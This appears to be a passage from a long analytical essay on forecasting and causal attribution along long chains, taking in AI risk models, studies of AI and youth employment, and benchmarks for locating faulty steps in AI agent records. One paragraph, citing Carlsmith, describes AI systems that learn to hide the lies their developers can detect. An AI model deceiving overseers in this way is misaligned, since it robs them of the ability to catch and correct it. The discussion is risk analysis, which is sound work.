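A forecast about people can change what they do, and so alter the outcome it predicted. The sociologist Robert Merton made this point in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, but Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer helped to spur workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had predicted.

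Suppose a financial crisis has a 40% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that for every 10 percentage points of risk in a public forecast, people take precautions that remove 6 points. If a forecaster ignores this and announces 40%, the true risk falls to 16%. The accurate forecast is 25%, because the precautions then remove 15 points. Finding that figure requires knowing how strongly people will respond, which may be harder to estimate than the original risk. If no crisis comes, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent one.

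Reactions can also increase a risk. In the nuclear sketch, a credible forecast that one side will strike early in a crisis gives its rival a reason to strike even earlier.

Merton identified several sources of unanticipated consequences besides self-defeating predictions. One is ignorance, which includes cases where so many circumstances interact that nobody could work out the result. Another is error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what comes after it. Finally, some people act because their basic values require it, without regard to the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which produced wealth that then undermined the self-denial. He was explaining why people are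 surprised by the results of their own actions, but ignorance and error affect an outside forecaster just as much. Interests and values create a different problem, because the forecaster has to predict the behaviour of people who may not be looking ahead at all.

Carlsmith's fourth premise depends heavily on how people react to early failures. He gave it a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller failures to alert people before AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage. But he doubted that such warnings would be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect, and a more capable system is better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Warnings could therefore become rarer while the danger grew. He compares this with climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated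 the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

In this case, both the people and the machine react, and ordinary engineering models do not allow for a machine that does. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such a machine to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. An analyst can estimate how often a pump fails from its parts, but a system that finds new ways to reach its goal may fail in ways that no analyst has included in a fault tree.

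Long chains are hard to forecast partly because they usually give more people more time to react, and each reaction can change the probability of every later link. But length is not the main cause of the difficulty, since one inattentive operator was enough to create it in the Tempe crash.

### Whether remote effects cancel out

Moral philosophers have extended the forecasting problem to all the consequences of an act, for all time. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman uses such cases against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. He argues that we can foresee only a tiny part of those consequences, so we cannot use them to decide what to do.

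The effects of even a trivial act probably don't fade with time, as Greaves (2016) shows in *Cluelessness*. If someone helps an old lady across the road, both of them will slightly delay other people on the way home. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, and everything that person does, with all its effects, is partly a consequence of helping the old lady. The number of people affected this way grows with each generation.

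We also can't expect the good and bad effects to actually cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, their total behaves like the random steps in the error calculation, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. Someone who bets £1 on each of a hundred fair coin tosses will typically end up about £10 ahead or behind, and after ten thousand tosses about £100.

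The same gambler's *expected* gain is zero, and Greaves argues that the expected gain is what matters for a decision. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly matching story in which not helping her does. Neither story is more plausible, so they should have equal probability. They cancel when we compare the two acts, and only the foreseeable effects remain.

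Lenman objects to this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no evidence to favour any of them. The principle can contradict itself. It gives a book of unknown colour a one-half probability of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but replies that some restricted version must be true, because everyone relies on one when judging a coin they know nothing about, as do statisticians who begin analysing a medical trial without favouring any result. Nobody has stated exactly what the restriction should be, but the two matching stories about the dictator seem to her a clear case of justified indifference.

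Greaves calls these cases simple cluelessness. They differ from complex cluelessness, where there are some reasons to expect one act to have much better remote effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Its evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, and they have good data on these. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, which could matter more than the direct benefit. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no basis for treating them as equally strong and cancelling them.

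We can describe this situation with a set of probabilities, all consistent with the evidence, instead of a single probability. Greaves suggests that we are clueless when the best act depends on which probability in the set we use. A permissive rule allows any act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so when we are clueless between two acts, it allows both. A strict rule forbids an act if an alternative is better on even one, which may rule out both. Greaves does not claim to settle which rule is right.

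Two years before Greaves's paper, Burch-Brown gave Lenman a different answer in *Clues for Consequentialists*. She argued on statistical grounds that he is too pessimistic, because some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even when nobody can trace the effects of a single act. Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

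If the distinction holds, forecasters can use it to decide which effects to ignore. An analyst of the nuclear sketch can ignore the chance that a submarine-tracking programme will lead, through a delayed commuter, to the birth of a future warmonger, because cancelling the programme could just as easily do the same. But the analyst still has to consider whether better surveillance would calm a crisis by giving each side earlier warning of an attack. That effect and the temptation to strike early are both systematic, but the first lowers the risk of war and the second raises it, and there is no reason to think they are equally strong.

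### What models of AI risk can quantify

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) tries to make such chains explicit by drawing flowcharts for six catastrophic AI risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart traces the steps of one scenario from a hazard, through the event that releases it, to the resulting harm.

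The flowcharts help show where someone could intervene. For biological weapons, developers could limit what a design tool can do, or governments could prepare to contain an outbreak. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, and the flowcharts can't be added up into an estimate of total risk, because each covers only one of many scenarios. They are also vaguer where the causes are political. Chin doesn't name a specific trigger for geopolitical conflict, writing only that it "could be triggered by any event".

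Chin classes four of six risks as linear and the other two, gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict, as non-linear, meaning that feedback and interactions can turn small disturbances into large harms. Linear chains can still be long, as with environmental damage, which builds up over many years through energy demand, power generation and the climate. Chin recommends traditional risk-management techniques for linear risks and methods that study whole systems for non-linear ones, which suggests that feedback is a bigger obstacle to standard methods than length.

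In the framework proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors estimate the probability of harm numerically. They work forwards from what an AI system can do, as in an event tree, and backwards from possible harms, as in a fault tree, then split each scenario into steps. A simple version multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they misuse it.

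Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands instead of giving an exact figure. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. They must record their evidence and assumptions at each step. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified.

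Broad bands avoid false precision, but errors still grow as the chain lengthens. If each link in a five-link chain is independently wrong by a factor of 2, the typical overall error is a factor of 4.7, which would move the answer by one band at most. If all ten links of a longer chain are wrong by the same factor in the same direction, the overall error is a factor of 1,024, or about three bands. If assessors know each of five steps only to within a factor of ten, the possible answers span a factor of 100,000, so a single band at the end may look far more certain than the steps behind it.

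The framework's summary gives the highest risk level of any scenario for each group of related features of an AI system, so that milder scenarios do not dilute a severe one. This makes sense for drawing attention to the worst path, but it does not add up the risks from all the paths. A hundred independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same harm, carry a combined risk of nearly 10%, while the highest single figure is still 0.1%. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall at each level, so a careful user could notice the difference.

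The evidence is strongest at the start of the chain, where developers can test whether a model has a capability and measure how often its safeguards fail. Once the effects spread into society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect most estimates to rest on structured expert judgement, informed by historical parallels and whatever data exist, because early signs of trouble are harder to detect and meaningful tests are harder to run. They aim for "a mediocre answer to the right question", deliberately favouring broad coverage over precision.

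An analyst can still use a model of this kind to make some comparisons when the total risk is highly uncertain. Halving the probability of any one link in a path halves the probability of the whole path, however wrong the other estimates are. In the nuclear sketch, a measure that halved the chance of escalation would halve the risk from that path, whether the risk was 1% or 1 in 100,000. They could therefore rank two measures on the same path with some confidence, but could not say whether either was worth its cost. The ranking could fail if events took another path, or if people relied on the new safeguard and became less careful elsewhere.

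## Why the trace of a cause fades along a chain

An investigator who looks back after a harm knows which path events took, while a forecaster has to allow for every path they might take from the decision. But the investigator still has to show that the first event made a difference to the last, and in a long chain that difference may be too small to find.

### How effects multiply

Take a chain in which each event depends only on the one before it, plus chance. To compare links of different kinds, statisticians measure everything in standard deviations, which describe how widely something normally varies. A standardised effect of 0.5 means that when the cause rises by one standard deviation, the thing it affects rises by half of one on average. If the next link also has an effect of 0.5, only half of that half gets through, or 0.25. Over *k* links with effects *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, the total effect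 is the product:

*r* = *b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*ₖ

If the effects are linear, *r* is also the correlation between the first event and the last. The number of cases a researcher needs to detect it is roughly

*n* ≈ 3 + (2.80 / artanh *r*)²

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power). The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh *r*, is almost equal to *r* when *r* is small.

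| Links, each with an effect of 0.5 | Correlation between first and last event | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 123 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 8,000 |

Each extra link of 0.5 halves the correlation and so roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Stronger links reduce the correlation less. Five links with an effect of 0.9 each leave a correlation of 0.59, which a researcher could detect with about 20 cases, fewer than for a single link of 0.5. A direct effect of 0.03 would be as hard to detect as the five-link chain in the table.

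Researchers who can observe the events in the middle of the chain can test each link separately, which is much easier. To have an 80% chance of finding all five links, they would need about 48 cases for each, or 240 in total instead of 8,000. This works only if somebody recorded the middle events and the links connect, unlike those in the purple flame example.

### What later events can still reveal

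A theorem from information theory sets a more general limit. Suppose X, Y and Z happen in that order, and Z depends on X only through Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much someone who observes Y learns about X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A later event in the chain cannot carry more information about the first cause than an earlier one does. Because X affects Z only through Y, someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z. Y and Z together therefore carry exactly as much information about X as Y alone, and Z alone cannot carry more than the two together.

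For normally distributed events, a later event carries −½ log₂(1 − *r*²) bits of information about the cause, where *r* is the correlation between them. In the chain above, this falls from 0.21 bits after one link to 0.0007 bits after five. No analysis of the final event in a single case can recover the information lost along the chain. Collecting many cases helps because each adds a small amount.

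The inequality allows a link to preserve all the information it receives, as when someone makes a perfect copy of a file. It also limits investigators only when the later event is their sole evidence. In Tempe, the car's log recorded the software's decision, and a log of an AI agent's actions can do the same for a longer chain.

A harm can grow along a causal chain even as information about its cause is lost. Either a dropped match or a lightning strike can burn down a forest, and the fire may destroy the evidence of which one started it.

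### Confounders, delay and missing comparisons

Real chains rarely meet the condition that each event depends only on the one before it. Suppose the five-link chain has a true effect of 0.031, and a confounder has a modest effect of 0.2 on both the first event and the last. The confounder alone produces a correlation of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, which is larger than the real effect. More data will not help, because a sample large enough to detect the real effect will also detect the confounder's correlation. If the real effect were 0.5, the same confounder would hardly matter. Each link can also have its own confounders, so testing the links one by one means ruling out different alternative explanations each time.

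Delay gives outside events more time to interfere, and it means much of the effect may not have happened yet. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, says studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI is still modest.

Widespread adoption creates the opposite problem, because it leaves too few non-users for comparison. If a share *p* of people use a technology, the sample needed to detect a given difference between users and non-users is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The required sample is smallest when half of people use the technology, about 5 times larger at 95%, and about 25 times larger at 99%. Once everyone uses it, no sample is large enough. The last few non-users are also likely to be unusual in other ways. Genre and Parpais, writing for France's central bank, report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20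 employees were already using generative AI at the start of 2026.

### AI and young people's jobs

Economists studying whether AI is reducing employment among young people face all of these problems. The suspected chain starts when a developer releases a capable language model. Firms adopt it, it takes over junior employees' tasks, the firms advertise fewer junior posts, and a young person does not find work. Researchers cannot follow this chain through every employer, so they compare occupations. They call an occupation exposed if generative AI could do or speed up many of its tasks, and they look at what has happened to young workers in exposed occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

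In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed US records from the payroll company ADP and found no widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people, and the researchers found no sign that more of those already employed were leaving.

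*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in hiring. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed French occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés à l'IA générative*. That gap of 20.8 percentage points compares with 3.8 among workers over 50.

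Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in 2026. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, including among young workers. Youth hiring had fallen more in jobs with little exposure to AI.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
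| Data | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month | Administrative records of hires and departures | Labour force surveys |
| Outcome | Number of employees | Number of permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 | Six months before November 2022 against six months before August 2026 |
| More exposed jobs | Down 11% | Down 28.3% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
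| Less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

These results can all be accurate, partly because they measure different things. In France, departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations. Suppose a group of firms has 1,000 young employees and used to hire 300 and lose 300 a year. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, the firms will hire 216 and lose 231. Employment will fall by only 1.5% that year, even though young jobseekers will find far fewer openings. A hiring rate that divides hires by the number of employees can also hide a change, because it stays the same when both shrink in the same proportion.

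The choice of ages matters too. In the US data, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25, but only about 5 for those aged 26 to 30. The Canadian age group runs from 15 to 29, so it mixes recent graduates with school pupils in part-time jobs and people with several years of experience. A gap confined to the early twenties could easily disappear when averaged over the whole group.

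The samples also differ. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data and about 2 in the survey, not distinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, however, it was above 20 points in both. Changes in how the survey weights its respondents may explain some of the discrepancy, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figure to the whole economy.

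A fourth difference is the starting point. US employment in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, during the pandemic boom, and has since lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that decline reversed the earlier gain. The decline continued long afterwards, and the other 17 points need a different explanation. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, suggests that firms may have hired too many people then, and also points to American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration. The Bank of Canada compared with 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and found that unemployed workers had more difficulty getting hired in highly exposed jobs than in less exposed ones.

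When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the US gap of 18 points falls to 9. What this drop means depends on where education belongs in the chain. Education could be a confounder, if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills and made employers less willing to hire them regardless of AI. In that case, the adjustment removes a false effect. But education could also be part of the mechanism, if AI is especially good at replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, and then the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The researchers cannot tell from the employment data which is happening, and they treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

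The same ambiguity makes it hard to divide the damage between causes. According to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attribute a 2.9-point rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to a shortage of vacancies, and a 1.1-point rise to employers' shift towards AI-related and specialised roles. If AI is one reason employers advertise fewer vacancies, some of the 2.9-point rise is also due to AI.

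AI may also have changed the comparison group. In November 2022, the exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in the US sample. Suppose AI did not reduce the total number of young workers employed and only moved some of them into less exposed work. Without AI, employment in both groups would then have fallen by about 2%, in line with the overall trend for young workers. AI would have lowered employment in the exposed occupations by about 9%, not 19%, because the workers who moved would have shrunk one group and enlarged the other.

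These alternatives do not easily explain some of the evidence for AI's role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to it, but not where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, and adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates left the gap almost unchanged.

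Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that nearly 600 of the some 6,000 firms in the French study used AI intensively, and that their hiring of young people had fared worse than other firms' since late 2022. But the researchers measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had appeared, so they cannot tell whether firms hired fewer juniors after adopting AI or were already cutting back when they adopted it.

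Norway should be a good place to look for an early effect of AI on jobs, because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%. Researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers especially vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

The American and French data make it likely that something has reduced hiring specifically among young people in occupations exposed to AI. They do not yet show how much of the reduction is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. The suspected chain has only about four links. Most of the difficulty in isolating AI's effect arises because employers are also responding to interest rates, tariffs and the aftermath of a pandemic.

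### Long chains that scientists have traced

Lung tumours usually appear decades after a person's first cigarette, yet the link between smoking and lung cancer is among the best established in medicine. In 1951, the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began a study of more than 34,000 male doctors that ran for fifty years. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.17 per 1,000 lifelong non-smokers and 2.49 per 1,000 current smokers, a rate about 15 times as high.

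Even this effect produces only a weak correlation, because few people die of lung cancer in any given year. If half of the men smoke, these death rates imply a correlation of about 0.03 between smoking and dying of lung cancer that year, almost the same as in the five-link chain. Doll and Hill could detect it because they followed tens of thousands of men for many years.

Large numbers did not rule out confounders. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smoking itself did nothing, a single factor could explain a fifteenfold risk only if it were at least fifteen times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found a gene close to that. The gap in young people's employment is so much smaller that a modest confounder could explain a large part of it,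 as the adjustment for education shows.

Other studies supplied evidence about the steps between smoking and cancer. Tobacco tar produced tumours when researchers painted it on mice, a result that Fisher's proposed gene for both smoking and lung cancer would not explain. In 1996, biochemists showed that a chemical in smoke damages a tumour-suppressing gene at the points where smokers' lung cancers often have mutations. Doctors who gave up smoking had much lower death rates than those who continued. None of these findings proves the whole chain, but each supports a different part of it.

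*Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) used a similar approach to link the emissions of individual fossil-fuel companies to economic losses from extreme heat. It split the chain into three links and used separate evidence for each, because looking for a direct correlation between a company's sales and incomes in the tropics would have been hopeless. First, it used a simple climate model to calculate the global temperature with and without one company's emissions. It then used established patterns of warming to convert the difference into hotter days in each region. Finally, it estimated the income lost to those hotter days from the statistical relationship between past heat and economic growth.

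They estimate that emissions linked to Chevron, including those from customers burning its fuel, very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of losses from 1991 to 2020. The upper figure is more than four times the lower one, but both are far from zero. The link from emissions to warming is unusually easy to analyse because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. The link from warming to economic losses is more open to dispute because it depends on how people and firms cope with heat. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a rival would have sold the missing oil if Chevron had not, which is the same problem as in the second assassin case.

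Both chains are longer than the one from AI to a young person's job. Scientists could trace them because they had many observations, understood the mechanism, and could gather evidence about individual links without measuring the whole chain. Most of the intermediate steps were also biological or physical, so they did not depend on what anyone expected or decided.

### From a population to a person

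Proof that smoking causes most lung cancer in smokers does not settle why one particular smoker fell ill. Epidemiologists often estimate the probability of causation in such a case from the relative risk, RR, which is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If the unexposed rate shows how many exposed people would have come to harm anyway, the share of cases caused by the exposure is

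(RR − 1) / RR

For a relative risk of 2 the formula gives 50%, and for 1.2 it gives about 17%. For the British doctors' relative risk of nearly 15, it gives 93%. At that rate, about 93 of every 100 smokers who died of lung cancer would not have died of it if they had never smoked, but we cannot tell from the formula which seven would have.

The formula also depends on several assumptions. There must be no confounding, meaning the two groups would have had the same rate of harm without the exposure. The exposure must not prevent the harm in anyone. If it causes 30 cases and prevents 10, only 20 extra cases appear in the statistics, and the formula gives too low a figure. It also misses cases that the exposure only brings forward, such as a cancer that would otherwise have developed ten years later. Finally, the person must resemble the group. Among the doctors, the probability was about 87%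 for men who smoked fewer than 15 cigarettes a day and 96% for those who smoked 25 or more, so an average for all smokers would be wrong for both.

The formula, applied to jobs, shows how a large effect on a population can be almost invisible in individual cases. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the fall in permanent hires of young people in France's most exposed occupations at 75,000 a year. Suppose there were ten applicants for each of these jobs in 2022, that the number of applicants has not changed, and that AI caused the whole gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. About 72 of every 1,000 applicants now get a job, compared with about 93 without AI. AI therefore raises the number of rejections from 907 to 928, so the chance that it caused any particular rejection is about 2%. A rejected applicant could not show that AI was probably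 responsible, even though thousands of others like her would have been hired without it.

Better evidence about the individual, such as an email in which a manager cancels a vacancy because a chatbot can do the work, can change the answer. A jury deciding whether social media harmed a particular user needs this kind of evidence as well as the population studies.

### Planned comparison groups

In Fast Company's *How generative AI is reshaping prospects for Gen Z* (2025), Brynjolfsson acknowledges that his team ran no experiment in which some companies got language models and others did not. Such an experiment would remove the main difficulty with the employment studies. If a coin toss decides which firms get a tool first, interest rates, pandemic over-hiring and the quality of management will on average be the same in both groups. Researchers can then attribute any later difference beyond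 what chance would produce to the tool, without knowing the steps in between.

In a staged rollout, every group eventually receives the technology, but in random order, so researchers can compare those who have it with those still waiting. Companies often introduce software gradually anyway, so randomising the order may add little work. They have to randomise it before everyone has the technology, because nobody can recreate the comparison group afterwards.

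Random assignment deals with confounders, but it does not make a faint effect stronger. Detecting the effect of a five-link chain, with an effect of 0.5 at each link, still requires about 8,000 cases. A staged rollout can also end too soon. If the last group receives the tool after one year and the harm takes five years to develop, the groups will have had almost the same exposure by the time there is anything to measure.

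An experiment can also miss the people who are harmed. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the gradual, non-randomised introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support workers. The assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average, and the least experienced gained most. But everyone in the study already had a job, so it could not show whether the company, or its competitors, would later hire fewer beginners.

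Effects can also spread from one group to the other. If firms with AI win customers from firms without it, the comparison firms shrink and the measured difference will be wrong. Economists can deal with some of this by randomising whole areas. In a French experiment published in 2013, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues offered young graduates help in finding work, and varied the share of jobseekers who received the offer across 235 local areas, from none to all. Those who received it were more likely to find stable jobs at first, but partly at the expense of graduates in the same area who did not. An experiment within a single area would have used those displaced graduates as a comparison group and overstated the benefit.

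Randomising areas instead of people makes the effective sample much smaller, because the number of independent cases is closer to the number of areas than to the number of people. With 235 areas, researchers could reliably detect correlations down to about 0.18. That is enough to detect an effect through two links of 0.5 each (0.25), but not through three (0.125). For harms that work through a single worldwide system, such as the nuclear rivalry in the opening sketch, there is no second system for comparison.

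## How well the faulty step can be found in a record of AI actions

Economists have to infer why a particular firm advertised one fewer junior post, because nobody recorded the reason. But the software that runs AI agents can save every message and action. If missing evidence were the only reason long chains are hard to trace, an investigator with a complete record could find the step that caused a failure, however long the record was. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving language models the records of failed tasks and asking them where the task went wrong.

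### The decisive error

The best-known test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work together on one task. Typically one agent plans the work while others search the web, read files or write code. The record lists their messages and actions in order, and each counts as a step. The systems finished with a wrong answer rather than crashing. A model taking the test must name the agent responsible and the faulty step.

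The benchmark's creators call this step the decisive error, and define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run as it would have gone with a correct action at step *t*. For a failed run, the decisive error is

*t*\* = min { *t* : Ω(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

This is the but-for test plus a rule for choosing between several causes. Suppose one agent opens the wrong year's accounts at step 4, a second copies a figure from them at step 9, and a third approves the figure at step 15. If a correct action at any one of these steps would have made the task succeed, all three are causes under the but-for test, and the rule selects the earliest, step 4.

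Human annotators spent about 84 hours labelling the records, or 27 minutes per failure, and were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels. They judged what a correction would have changed by reading the record, without running the system again, so each label is an untested expert opinion.

### Longer records

In 2025, the best average results on the Who&When benchmark were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the faulty step. Step accuracy was close to zero on the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps. Part of the reason for the low step accuracy was how researchers posed the question. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions, which raised the step accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the benchmark's longer records from 6% to 24%. Without the numbers, a model could presumably spot the error but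 miscount the steps.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for Who&When's two sets of records, which average 9 and 29 steps.

| Model | Right step, short records | Right step, long records | Right agent, short records | Right agent, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
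| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |

All five models found the faulty step less often in the longer records, but longer records also have more wrong answers to choose from. In 2025, a random guess found the step in 19.1% of the short records and 4.2% of the long ones. Opus 5 did 2.7 times as well as chance on the short records and 8.5 times as well on the long ones.

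Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because faulty steps are not spread evenly through a record. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the record, is right for 12% of the long records. Opus 5 did about three times as well as that rule, which is similar to its advantage over chance on the short records, so much of its lower accuracy on long records may come simply from having more steps to choose from. It still missed the faulty step in nearly two-thirds of the long records, which limits its use to a developer who needs to find that step.

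The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long records, so Opus 5 found the step in 32 of the short records and 10 of the long ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −7 to about 37 percentage points, so there may be no real difference. The other four models add less evidence than they seem to, because all five were tested on the same records, and a few unusually hard ones would lower every score. The way the systems were built may also have affected the scores, since software assembled the teams of agents behind the short records, whereas people designed the system behind the long ones.

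Four of the five models were better at naming the agent that caused the failure in the long records than in the short ones. This could be chance too, but a longer record has more steps and not necessarily more agents, so a model may correctly name the web-browsing agent without knowing which of its fifteen page visits was the mistake.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected much longer records for *LongRCA Bench*, with an average of 156 steps. In half of the 1,140 failures, at least 48 steps followed the faulty one. Using the same language model, five existing methods found the faulty step in 30.4–36.4% of the Who&When records but only 2.8–13.2% of the new ones. The researchers' own method found it in 24.1% of the new records. This method summarises the record in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the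 error. On a sample of 200 records, it found the faulty step in 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the drop in accuracy from Who&When does not isolate the effect of length, because the tasks and systems differ too. Within their own collection, all six methods did best on the shortest group of records, but accuracy did not fall steadily with length after that, or consistently with the number of steps after the error. Their own method was most accurate, at 38.3%, on programming tasks whose records averaged 287 steps, and about half as accurate on shorter travel-planning records. The older methods all scored below 8% on the same programming tasks, so some methods may handle long records much better than others.

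The evidence for an effect of distance is better in one system, Magentic-One, in which a central agent directs several others and changes the plan when they get stuck. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their method located 52% of the errors that came late in a record from this system, 19% of those in the middle and 8% of the early ones. They suggest that an early planning mistake may become visible only when a later step fails. In two other systems, accuracy was about the same for early and late errors.

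People find long records difficult too. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators' agreement was 0.91 on customer-service records averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on programming records averaging 120 steps, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The code may have lowered agreement as much as the length did. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. A model as good as one of these annotators would match another annotator about 40% of the time. This comparison is rough because experts reviewed the final labels, but it makes model scores of 24% or 30% look less poor.

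To isolate the effect of a record's length, researchers would need to put the same mistake into records of different lengths. *Who&When Pro* (2026) provides most of what this requires. It produced 12,326 failed runs by exactly replaying the beginnings of successful runs, inserting a failure and letting the runs continue, so the location of each fault is known without relying on an annotator's opinion. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps, and an inserted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

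### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may name the wrong step even though it has the information to find the right one. Before answering, a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on the activations at the end of each step to separate faulty steps from the others. The probe scores each step by a weighted sum of these activations and picks the step with the highest score.

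The test covered seven small models whose internal workings are open to inspection. At best, Qwen 7B identified the faulty step in 14.3% of the short records and 7.1% of the long ones. A probe of the same model's internal workings found it in 47.6% of the short records and 28.6% of the long ones, not far below the accuracy of answers from Opus 5, a much more capable model.

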